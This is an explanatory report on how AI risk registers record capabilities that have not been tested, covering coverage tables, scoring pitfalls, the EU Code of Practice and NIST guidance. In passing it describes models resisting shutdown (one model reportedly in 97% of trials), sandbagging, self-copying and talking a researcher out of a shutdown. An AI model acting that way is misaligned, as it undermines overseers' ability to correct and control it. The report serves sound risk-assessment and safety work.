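# How AI hazard lists and risk rankings treat capabilities that have not been assessed

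## What an unassessed capability is and how a blank becomes a low score

AI developers, regulators and safety researchers keep lists of the ways an AI system could cause harm. They score each entry, usually from low to high, and work on the highest scores first. Suppose one list rates a model "low" both for hacking and for copying itself onto outside servers. Testers spent three weeks trying to get the model to break into a simulated network, and it failed. Nobody has tested the copying; an employee entered "low" because the form would not save with an empty field. The list shows the same rating for both, so a manager reading it cannot tell that only hacking was tested.

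The entry for self-copying is an unassessed item, which means a hazard, listed or not, for which nobody has produced the evidence needed to score it. AI probably has many such items. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a significant shortage of high-quality, widely adopted tests for frontier models, the most capable ones.

### Hazard, capability and risk

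A hazard is a potential source of harm, a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes from safety engineering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines a capability as a task that a person or an AI system can perform, together with how competently they perform it under specific conditions. Writing working attack code is a capability, while an attack on a hospital by criminals using that code is a hazard. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that AI writers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. This makes it easy to miss that tests mostly measure capability, while the list scores risk. Even a very good test of attack code supplies only part of the score for the hospital,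 because it doesn't measure how many criminals would try to attack or how well the hospital defends itself.

Organisations record hazards in a risk register, a table that lists each hazard's score, evidence and owner. They then need a rule for how much risk is too much. Older industries often state the rule as a probability. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a developer's safety framework (its published rules for handling dangerous models) requires added safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such thresholds make capability a stand-in for risk. Under many frameworks, the developer also assigns a model to a risk tier, a graded level within a category of risk. As of early 2026, OpenAI's tiers were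 "High" and "Critical", and NVIDIA scored models from 1 to 5.

### Where the blank enters

Risk management has a usual order, which Ziosi and colleagues take from international standards. After a planning stage, in which the organisation decides what it will count as acceptable, the work runs as follows:

1. Identification: people look for hazards and write them down.
2. Analysis: they gather evidence and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
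3. Evaluation: they compare the estimates with the limits they set during planning.
4. Mitigation: they reduce the risks that exceed those limits, then estimate again.

A blank can enter at either of the first two steps, identification and analysis. If nobody thinks of a hazard during identification, the register has no row for it. If the hazard is listed but analysis yields no usable evidence, its row has no score. Neither gap has any effect until evaluation, when people compare scores with limits and have to treat a missing score as some value. By mitigation, they usually no longer see the gap, because they work from the list of risks that exceeded a limit.

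The order in which people run tests can make this worse. *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to measure the most significant risks first. This is sensible when tests are expensive, but an organisation has to estimate significance before it has measured anything, so a hazard guessed to be minor is tested last, even though the test could correct the guess. NIST also asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, which at least leaves a record of them.

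### Five ways to be unassessed

A gap is hardest to notice when the capability is not on the list at all, because there is no empty cell to see. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice names four risks that every provider of the most powerful models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation, which is the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness. The Code is a voluntary way for these providers to show compliance with the EU AI Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares developers' frameworks, and it lists manipulation among the risks that Google and NVIDIA cover but not in the entries for OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Those three companies may well test for it under another policy, but a risk register copied from their frameworks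 would have no row for it.

Some capabilities appear on a hazard list but have no test in popular public benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models). In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort all 194,955 questions from six such benchmarks by the capabilities and behavioural tendencies that the EU Code lists. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. They found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. However, they left out coding benchmarks, and developers have their own tests, including research-engineering tasks that bear directly on automated AI research. The study's figures describe how the questions are spread across the Code's list. Measuring coverage, the share of listed items for which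 relevant tests exist and have been run, would also require a record of which tests developers ran. Still, anybody who fills in a register from these benchmarks alone will have nothing to enter in three important rows.

**Tested only by proxy.** In a proxy test, evaluators measure something easier than the capability in question and take the result as an indication of it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives several examples. Multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology stand in for the ability to help build a weapon, and repairs to real software stand in for the ability to act autonomously. "Capture the flag" exercises, in which the model hunts for hidden information on a deliberately weak system, stand in for real cyberattacks. A proxy can understate or overstate the danger. According to the guide,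 capture the flag exercises cover only limited aspects of real attacks, which could hide a danger, and benchmarks ignore outside obstacles such as restricted access to hazardous materials, so a high score on biology questions can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

A capability can be **tested with an inconclusive result**. In 2025 several developers said they could not rule out that further testing would show their new models had crossed a capability threshold. They had run evaluations and could truthfully have marked the capability "assessed", but the results did not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold. A low score can be just as inconclusive. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a poor result reflects a lack of ability, a refusal to answer, or "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance).

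A capability may have been tested only once, on an older model or with weak effort. Developers often judge a new model by comparing its benchmark scores with those of a model they have already examined in depth. If the new model is only modestly better and still looks far from any threshold, they may not examine it in depth. This saves a lot of work, and many developers fix in advance how large an improvement, or how long a gap, will trigger a fuller assessment. Without such a limit, developers could end up judging a current model by a study of a much earlier one, after a string of improvements that were each too small to prompt a new study.

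Weak effort in testing is harder to spot because the test is recent and the model is the right one. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean drawing out what a model can do by giving it good instructions, tools and enough time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied how models perform when they can use more tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed up to 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with a typical published limit of 64,000. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, they raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million. They also let models submit answers repeatedly.

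Larger budgets improved performance substantially on both benchmarks and on hacking tasks, though some other benchmarks showed weaker gains. Newer models reached higher performance at large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget can understate ability by more with each generation. Results also depend on the scaffold, the supporting program that supplies tools and manages steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) treats published scores as a mixture of what the model can do and what its scaffold lets it do. The definition of a capability therefore needs the phrase "under specific conditions". If a model scores "low" at 64,000 tokens and the register gives only the word "low", a reader will take it as a finding about the model in general rather than about its performance at that budget.

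The five categories overlap, and they are not equally bad. A decision-maker can learn far more from an inconclusive test by a competent team than from an empty row. The categories belong together because in each case any score goes beyond what the evidence supports.

### Four routes from blank to low score

An unassessed hazard can end up at the bottom of a ranking because of how the scores are calculated or how a rule is worded, even if nobody believes the hazard is small.

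Common spreadsheet programs treat an empty cell as zero when multiplying, which is the crudest way a blank becomes a low score. Many risk registers multiply severity by likelihood, each scored from 1 to 5. If a hazard has the maximum severity of 5 but no likelihood score because nobody has run the test, its priority comes out as 0, below that of a trivial hazard that scored 1 on both scales.

Adding up scores produces the same effect without any software quirk. Suppose one laboratory tests a model for eight hazards, scores each at 2 and reports a total of 16. Another laboratory tests a similar model for only five of the eight, also scores each at 2, and reports 10. The second model looks safer only because it was not tested for the other three hazards. If the scale starts at 1, leaving a hazard out of the sum counts it as 0, which is lower than any score it could have received. Averaging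 would give both models a 2, which assumes that the untested hazards are as bad as the average tested one. Weighted sums are an established way to combine risks, but Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, so for now this problem affects comparative rankings and composite scores more than developers' release decisions.

Third, a blank has the same effect as a low score when a framework uses cut-offs that only scored items can meet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, NVIDIA's framework requires a detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval for a risk scored 4, and involves an independent committee for a risk scored 5. An unscored risk meets neither condition, so it reaches those people only if another rule requires it or an alert employee refers it. The coding company Magic applies its cut-off earlier,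 when a model passes set scores on capability benchmarks. The company then either halts development or adds protections and tests for dangerous capabilities. An ability that grows without raising the model's scores on those benchmarks will not trigger the tests that could reveal it.

The last route is a rule that safeguards apply only once somebody has shown a capability. Most frontier safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments of this kind. In the version the report describes, Anthropic committed to adding security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model "is found to have" the ability to meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass harm. Because the condition depends on what people have found, a model that nobody examined fails to meet it, just like one that testers examined thoroughly and cleared. Frameworks commonly reduce the problem by requiring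 an evaluation before the developer decides on safeguards, and the developers who could not rule out dangerous capabilities in 2025 added protections anyway. Those protections depend on the capability being on the list and on the evaluation being a serious attempt.

### A blank is not a warning either

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that an inability to measure a risk implies neither that the risk is high nor that it is low, so reading every blank as a hidden danger would also be a mistake. The reason for the blank can be informative, however. Suppose a team skipped an expensive biology study because the model did worse on every biology benchmark than an earlier model that proved safe. That reason gives some support to a low guess, whereas skipping the study because nobody has worked out how to run one gives no support.

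The likely direction of error is clearer for a capability that has been tested imperfectly than for one that has not been tested. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that testers manage to produce is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so assessments tend to underestimate the worst case. This is a reason to distrust a reassuring result from a cursory test, but it gives no estimate of how dangerous an untested capability is.

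Whoever ranks the list still has to put something in the blank cell. An item's default is the value or treatment it receives without an assessment. A low default gives the item the lowest score or drops it from the list, and the four routes tend to produce this result without anyone choosing it. An average default gives the item the mean score of comparable assessed items. A precautionary default gives it a pessimistic score until evidence replaces the assumption.

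## Finding what has not been assessed

People can only choose a default for an unassessed item if they know it is unassessed. One way to find out is to list the hazards first, without considering the tests, then list the tests separately and compare the two. If the writers start from the tests, every hazard they list will have a test, and the comparison will show full coverage no matter how many hazards they missed.

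A coverage table records the comparison, with a row for each hazard or capability and a column for each test. Each cell shows whether the test measures that hazard or capability and, if so, whether anybody has run it and on which model. The table below is for an imaginary developer that has run three tests and knows of a fourth that another group published.

| Capability | Biology questions | Simulated network | Shutdown trials | Self-copying tasks |
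|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | none | run | none | none |
| Helping a novice make a biological weapon | run, proxy only | none | none | none |
| Resisting shutdown | none | none | run, older model | none |
| Copying itself onto outside servers | none | none | none | available, not run |
| Colluding with other AI systems | none | none | none | none |

The developer writes "none" in the empty cells so that readers don't think somebody forgot to fill them in. Most cells contain "none", which is normal because a biology quiz, for example, doesn't test hacking. The unassessed capabilities are the rows with no completed test, which here are self-copying and collusion. A test for self-copying already exists and the developer only has to run it, but somebody still has to find or build one for collusion.

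The coverage figure depends on what the developer counts. Coverage is one row in five, or 20%, if only a direct test on the current model counts, and 60% if the biology proxy and the test on the older model also count. A developer that publishes a coverage figure should also publish its counting rule.

### Building the list of hazards

A coverage table doesn't show hazards that have no row, so its value depends on how people build the list. The quickest way to start is with an existing taxonomy, or classification, of known risks. Several exist for AI, and Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend using them because a company without a structured approach will probably miss risks. A taxonomy can also help people find hazards that nobody has written down. Koessler and Schuett take a general classification of global catastrophes in which AI appears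 only as a weapon. They combine its categories in a new way to identify a scenario in which people trust AI systems too much, the food supply comes to rely on them completely, and it then breaks down.

A taxonomy's categories are usually meant to cover everything, so a reader who has filled in every category may conclude that nothing is missing. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this misleading sense of completeness where empirical data are lacking. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to keep at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risk and to review them regularly, for example every three or six months. The second classification helps most if it divides the subject differently, such as by type of harm when the first is by cause, because two lists copied from the same source will have the same gaps.

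Structured brainstorming depends less on what earlier authors thought of. In hazard identification (HAZID), a group meets early in a project and lists hazards, the events that could set them off, the likely consequences and the existing safeguards. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is more systematic. The group applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a process, then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow.

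Suppose the system is an AI agent that buys supplies for a company, and a person has to approve each purchase. The parameter is the agent's requests for approval:

- "No" request means that the agent buys without asking.
- "More" requests could mean hundreds a day, which the person starts approving unread.
- "Less" could mean that the agent bundles fifty purchases into one request, with the unusual one near the bottom.

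The Structured What-If Technique, or SWIFT, uses looser prompts such as timing and amount. A group using it might ask what happens if a request arrives while the approver is asleep.

HAZOP finds departures from an intended design, so it poorly suits a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses and no single design to depart from. Ziosi and colleagues note that these methods are generally hard to apply to frontier AI because engineers developed them for bounded, predictable systems. Researchers have begun to adapt them, for instance by examining a model's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting as part of probabilistic risk assessment. Brainstorming also finds only what the participants can imagine. A group of only software engineers may never ask what the model could do for someone who has equipment for growing microbes.

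The fishbone method works backwards from a harm. The group writes the harm at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, draws categories of cause as the bones, and keeps asking "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett suggest using it on the testing process. If the harm is that a model avoids being switched off during a test, the categories might include the researchers and the test procedure. Causes in these categories could be that the model talks a researcher out of switching it off, or that nobody is watching during a change of shift.

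The fishbone method starts from a harm, so it cannot find a harm that nobody has named. If the group using it forgets a category of causes, it also misses every cause in that category. The diagram shows straight chains of cause and effect, so it would be a poor way to study feedback, such as a race in which each developer cuts its testing because its rivals have cut theirs.

Working forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to their possible causes catches different omissions, so it is worth doing both, although neither shows when the list is complete. Records of past incidents are a useful check on both methods because they contain events that no group would have thought of. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that drew the most public attention over the most likely or most severe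 ones. The databases also leave out any kind of event that has not happened yet.

### Hazards that must stay on the list

Assessing a long list of hazards takes a lot of work, so somebody eventually shortens the list. Hazards without data are the easiest to cut because nobody can show that they matter. To guard against this, Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that covers the most powerful models, has providers identify risks in two ways.

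One method is an open search, in which the provider lists risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to consider general research, what it knows about this model and similar ones (including incidents and near misses), and relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk, such as how quickly the harm could happen and whether it would be reversible. On that basis it decides which risks are "systemic", which roughly means large in scale and specific to the most capable models.

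The other way involves no such decision. Whatever its search found, the provider adds the four risks that the Code specifies for everyone, including loss of control.

A hazard without data can easily drop out of the open search, because the provider decides whether to keep a risk by analysing it and may have nothing to analyse. A specified risk is on the list before anybody looks at the evidence. Later measures require the provider to write scenarios for that risk, run model evaluations, estimate its probability and severity, and decide with a safety margin whether it is acceptable. The provider must also define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Code allows other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks. If a test is missing, the provider therefore has to explain a gap in its assessment of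 a risk that might otherwise not have been listed.

The compulsory rows are very broad, however. Loss of control alone covers self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. A provider that had tested thoroughly for deception could fill in that row while knowing nothing about self-replication. An appendix to the same document lists 14 capabilities and 10 behavioural tendencies as possible sources of risk, which make much better rows for a coverage table.

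Hazards outside the four still depend on the open search, though the Code's preamble gives them some protection. There, signatories recognise the importance of precaution where data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and agree to consider where research and adoption are heading as well as where they are now. This principle is for interpreting the rules and does not determine whether a provider should keep any particular hazard.

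### What developers commit to

Developers' own frameworks contain much less on how to find hazards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the twelve frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the practice, 50% means it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

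Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total score. The median score for it was 16%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere, Microsoft and Naver to 32% for OpenAI. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 47%, so the low scores are not due only to an impossible standard.

Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding new areas of risk. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says in its framework that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve companies describes a process for looking for risks outside its existing categories, so their lists could have the same gaps for years without any company breaking a commitment.

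Most of the frameworks cover between two and four areas of risk, and few explain why they leave others out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but they do not explain how the excluded risks fail to meet them. The criteria Stelling and colleagues report include that a risk be "measurable", so a company can drop a hazard because no test for it exists. This rule has a practical basis, since a company cannot set a capability threshold for something it cannot measure, but a hazard without a test should go on a separate list for test development so that it is reconsidered.

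Cohere gives its reasons more openly. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and risks from autonomy and self-replication, because it considers studies of their likelihood methodologically immature. Giving a reason is better than giving none, because outsiders can dispute it. But immature studies leave the likelihood unknown, and Cohere's framework treats these hazards as if someone had shown them to be unimportant. A provider following the EU Code could not remove nuclear weapons or loss of control from its list in this way.

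These scores measure published commitments. Stelling and colleagues did not count model reports, research papers or internal practice, so a company that searches for new hazards without promising to may still score poorly. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, so a badly designed process could still score well. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework, and Anthropic replaced its own framework in February 2026, after the assessment. The near-zero scores on new risks are still no less worrying for an outsider, who can rely only on the published commitments.

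### What public tests cover

The list of tests needs the same care. In their study of public benchmarks, Prandi and colleagues in effect filled in a coverage table, with the EU Code's capabilities and tendencies as rows and six benchmarks as columns. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers then compared these labels with those of three language models and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the experts most often. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. It then labelled the whole collection, and a question could receive several labels. The table shows some of the totals.

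| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
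| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

Even the large question counts overstate what the benchmarks measure. More than 88,000 of the questions counted as testing whether models make things up come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They are included mainly because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, but such errors are weak evidence of whether a model invents things in a long conversation.

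Combining the totals makes them more misleading. Prandi and colleagues grouped the rows under the Code's four specified risks and calculated that 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but they counted made-up facts and bias as parts of manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. They counted 844 questions for loss of control, but 813 of those are about misalignment with human intentions, and most of the 813 test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Only 31 questions cover other aspects of loss of control. It is worth reading a few of the questions behind a coverage figure before relying on it.

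The check on Gemini's labels gives only limited support to the zeros. The sample of 597 came from the same six benchmarks, so it probably contained few or no questions about self-replication, and good agreement on common topics does not show that Gemini would have labelled a rare one correctly. The format of the benchmarks is a better reason to believe the zeros, because a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a program can copy itself onto another server.

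Someone may have tested for these capabilities despite the zeros. Prandi and colleagues mention developers' own tests and often confidential evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo.

A later study looked in a more promising place. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely when they can use tools and take actions. Several of them fill rows that were empty in the earlier count:

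- RepliBench has 86 tasks related to self-replication, including copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and setting up computing power to run them.
- AgentMisalignment tests for avoiding oversight and resisting shutdown, among other behaviours.
- Shutdown Resistance ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and one of them, Grok 4, resisted being switched off in 97% of its trials.
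- ColludeBench and Colosseum test for collusion between agents.

The imaginary developer at the start of this section could therefore have found tests for its last row by searching the literature. A row is sometimes empty only because the list of tests is too short. The developer would need to search elsewhere for tests of automated AI research, because Li and colleagues left out benchmarks that measure how well agents perform tasks but don't evaluate safety.

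Li and colleagues also found that the number of benchmarks for a risk often overstates how thoroughly researchers have tested it. For example, all the benchmarks on autonomy and control run in isolated test environments, and few benchmarks overall come close to real conditions. They also ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which gives no evidence that the rankings agree. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks span three categories of risk. A model can be good at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page and still break rules to meet a sales target. But a developer cannot assume that a good result on one safety benchmark will carry over to another risk in its table.

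The catalogue also involved judgement, and another person might have filled in some cells differently. The first author decided which risks each benchmark covers, and three language models then checked the entries for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates reliability, because the models reviewed existing answers instead of starting from scratch.

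Completed tests can also leave a question open. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports converging evidence that some properties relevant to loss of control are plausible, and mixed evidence for others. It also cites research showing that results on many widely used safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general ability. A column labelled "safety" may therefore mostly measure how capable the model is. A coverage table needs entries such as "run, evidence mixed" for these tests, or the developer will count them as settled.

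A company that buys a model may not know which tests the developer ran. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM propose questionnaires for such companies in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025). They started with five risks from an existing taxonomy, several of which had no available benchmark. They kept those risks, asked a panel of five researchers when each risk should be a concern, and turned the answers into questions about the model and its intended use.

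Some of the questions ask what the model's documentation says about testing, and "Not found in the documentation" is an acceptable answer. If neither the documentation nor any public benchmark shows a test for toxic output, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag toxic output as a potential risk and send it to reviewers, because there is no evidence to the contrary. They leave the final choice to each organisation and illustrate the design with an imagined chatbot for a tourist attraction rather than a trial in a real company.

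## Recording a missing assessment

A coverage table shows which capabilities nobody has tested, but the people who decide on safeguards and releases usually work from the risk register. If the register has only one number for each hazard, it has nowhere to record that a capability has not been tested.

As with the "low" ratings for hacking and self-copying, a score of 10 out of 25 doesn't show whether it came from a careful study or an analyst's guess. The company needs to test for the hazard if the score was a guess, and otherwise to apply whatever safeguards it uses at 10.

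The size of a hazard and the quality of the evidence about it need separate fields, because a single adjusted score can't show both. If an analyst adds five points for weak evidence, a poorly studied hazard rated 10 gets the same score as a well-studied one rated 15. Once someone runs the test, the score will fall even if the result confirms the original estimate, and readers may think the hazard has shrunk. Subtracting points for weak evidence is worse, because a team could then keep a score low by not testing.

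### The fields of a register entry

Besides severity and likelihood, an entry needs seven fields:

- Status flag: whether anybody assessed the item, and how well. A short fixed list is enough, such as "assessed", "proxy only", "inconclusive", "out of date" and "not assessed".
- Score range: the lowest and highest score the item could have, given what nobody knows about it.
- Confidence rating: how strongly the evidence supports the score or range.
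- Reason for the gap: for example, that no test exists, or that one exists but the team had no time to run it.
- Model version and date: which model the entry describes, with which tools, and when somebody last checked it.
- Owner: a named person who can order the missing test.
- Review event: whatever forces the owner to reopen the entry.

The imaginary developer in the previous section ran shutdown trials on an older model and never ran the self-copying tasks that another group had published. Both tests are relevant to loss of control. The developer rates that hazard's severity 5 out of 5 but has no basis for choosing a likelihood from 1 to 5. Its register multiplies the two, so the score could be anywhere from 5 to 25. The table shows a good and a bad way to record this.

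| Field | Recorded well | Recorded badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Severity | 5 | 5 |
| Likelihood | Not assessed; 1 to 5 possible | 1 |
| Score | 5 to 25 | 5 |
| Status flag | Not assessed | No such field |
| Confidence rating | None; limited evidence, low agreement | No such field |
| Reason for the gap | Self-copying tasks not run; shutdown trials cover an older model only | No such field |
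| Model version and date | Model 4 with web access, 2 November 2026 | 2026 |
| Owner | Head of Research | Safety team |
| Review event | New tools, further training, a near miss or 1 February 2027, whichever comes first | As needed |

A later reader will take the 1 in the bad version as a finding that loss of control is very improbable. Entering 3 would give a score of 15, which looks more careful but is based on no more evidence.

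The range should narrow as evidence arrives. If new tests let the team rule out likelihoods of 1 and 5, the range becomes 10 to 20. If the severity were also uncertain, at 4 or 5, the original range would start at 4 × 1 = 4 instead of 5. A hazard with a well-supported score of 16 could be more or less serious than loss of control, so loss of control also has a range of possible positions in the ranking.

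Choosing the owner involves a conflict of interest. Under one arrangement that satisfies the EU Code, the executives who own the risks also run the activities that create them, such as research or product development. They can order a test quickly, but they also want to release the model. The European Commission therefore pairs them with a senior person who monitors risk management and is not responsible for those activities. It would make sense to let only this person change a status flag to "assessed".

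### What NIST and the EU Code require

Measure 1.1 of NIST's framework calls for organisations to properly document risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". NIST's *Measure*, a companion page of suggested actions, adds that they should justify the decision not to measure a risk and record any metrics they considered but did not use. This matches the "reason for the gap" field. Measure 1.1 doesn't include a score range, an owner or a review event, though NIST is revising the framework.

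The reason field should distinguish between risks that an organisation will not measure and risks that it cannot measure. The owner can fill the first kind of gap by paying for a test, but the second kind remains until someone invents one. NIST's suggestion about justification covers only risks that an organisation will not measure. Risks that it cannot measure need a written reason just as much, because a suitable test may appear a few months later and someone has to notice that the reason no longer applies.

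The order of NIST's steps creates another problem. Before organisations choose any measurements, NIST asks them in Map 5.1 to document how likely and how large each impact is, using sources such as incident reports and past uses of similar systems. A register may therefore already contain a likelihood when an organisation decides not to measure the risk. If it records that decision in a different file, the early estimate will look like a test result.

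Commitment 7 of the EU Code is much more detailed. A provider must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, though the Office can allow a short delay if the provider files an interim report. The Model Report has to include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins used;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
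- uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems;
- the risk estimates, and all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the limitations of the safety measures.

The second item works as a review event, because the provider must update the report if one of the listed conditions occurs. The provider must also update it if the model gains new tools, if further training or more computing power materially changes the model, if the model or a similar one is involved in a serious incident or near miss, or if better evaluation methods cast doubt on the earlier results. For its most capable models, the provider normally sends an update at least every six months even if nothing has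 gone wrong. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

A provider that follows all this will have filled in most of the seven fields. But Commitment 7 has no item for tests that nobody ran, so a provider that tested for deception but not self-replication could leave self-replication out of its report. The gap should appear in the justification, because the safety margin has to allow for uncertainty in the assessment. Even then, a reader might have to work out what is missing. Attaching the coverage table would solve this.

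Public documentation may contain even less. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft that may become the basis for an international standard, includes a template with a field for "Risk and Impact Analyses". Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that developers fill it in if somebody has already publicly documented harm and traced it to this model or a similar one. A hazard that nobody has examined is unlikely to meet that condition. Even when the recommendation applies, a developer can omit the field or leave it empty and still validly claim to follow the template. Readers then cannot tell whether the developer found no risks or did not look. Keeping most fields voluntary is reasonable because the draft is meant to suit many kinds of model, and any certification scheme could make this one compulsory. A smaller change would be to require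 developers to write "not assessed" wherever they have no analysis.

### Ways of flagging uncertainty

Status codes take the least effort, since somebody only has to pick one from a list. They show which assessments are missing, and a manager can filter the register for every row marked "not assessed". Conservationists similarly use a separate category for species that lack data. But a code alone doesn't show how severe a hazard could be, so a trivial hazard and a catastrophic one can have the same code. "Assessed" can mislead more than "not assessed", because it could describe either a three-week study or a quiz completed in an afternoon. The company should write down the minimum evidence that each code requires.

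A score range shows how serious a hazard could be, but whoever gives the range has to justify both ends. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which sets rules on uncertainty for the UN body that assesses climate research, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, requires authors who give a range to explain what determines its outer limits. It also warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, which can make their ranges too narrow. It suggests that members write down their own estimates before discussion starts.

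A range can still mislead a reader who takes the middle of it as the best estimate. The scale can also make the uncertainty look smaller than it is, so readers of the register need to know what each step means. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is little or no historical data for calculating precise probabilities of new or rare AI harms. If each step on the developer's likelihood scale means "ten times as likely", a likelihood anywhere from 1 to 5 covers a factor of 10,000, yet the score range of 5 to 25 suggests a factor of only five.

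A probability distribution gives the most information, because it also shows how probable each score is. Suppose experts assign probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% to likelihood ratings of 1 to 5. A hazard of severity 5 then has an average risk score (severity times likelihood) of 10.5 and a 15% chance of scoring 20 or more. A company could reasonably accept the average and still want protection against the higher scores.

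This method takes the most work because those percentages require good data or a formal survey of experts. Without either, a distribution can make ignorance look like knowledge. An analyst who knows nothing about a hazard might give each of the five likelihoods a 20% chance, which seems neutral. The average score is then 15, and if a summary includes only the average, the hazard looks the same as one that a team studied and scored at 15.

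The IPCC method keeps the quality of the evidence apart from the probability of the outcome. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Where they can, they combine the two into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". They express probability on a different scale:

| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
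| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

If a process is poorly understood or impossible to measure, the authors give only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If they know the direction or rough size of an effect, they add a confidence level when possible. They give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high or very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Using it that way would be like putting a 3 in an empty likelihood cell. Under these rules, the loss-of-control row gets "limited evidence, low agreement", with no confidence level or probability.

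With separate ratings for evidence and agreement, the owner can see what to do next. Limited evidence means more tests are needed, while robust evidence with low agreement means someone needs to find out why the experts disagree. Producing the ratings takes expert time because each judgement needs a written account of the evidence behind it.

A hurried reader may take "low confidence" to mean "low risk", although confidence is not a probability. "Unlikely" covers any probability up to 33%, and 33% would be a very high chance of a catastrophe. The guidance cites evidence that readers interpret likelihood words differently depending on how bad the outcome seems, so the register should print the percentages beside them.

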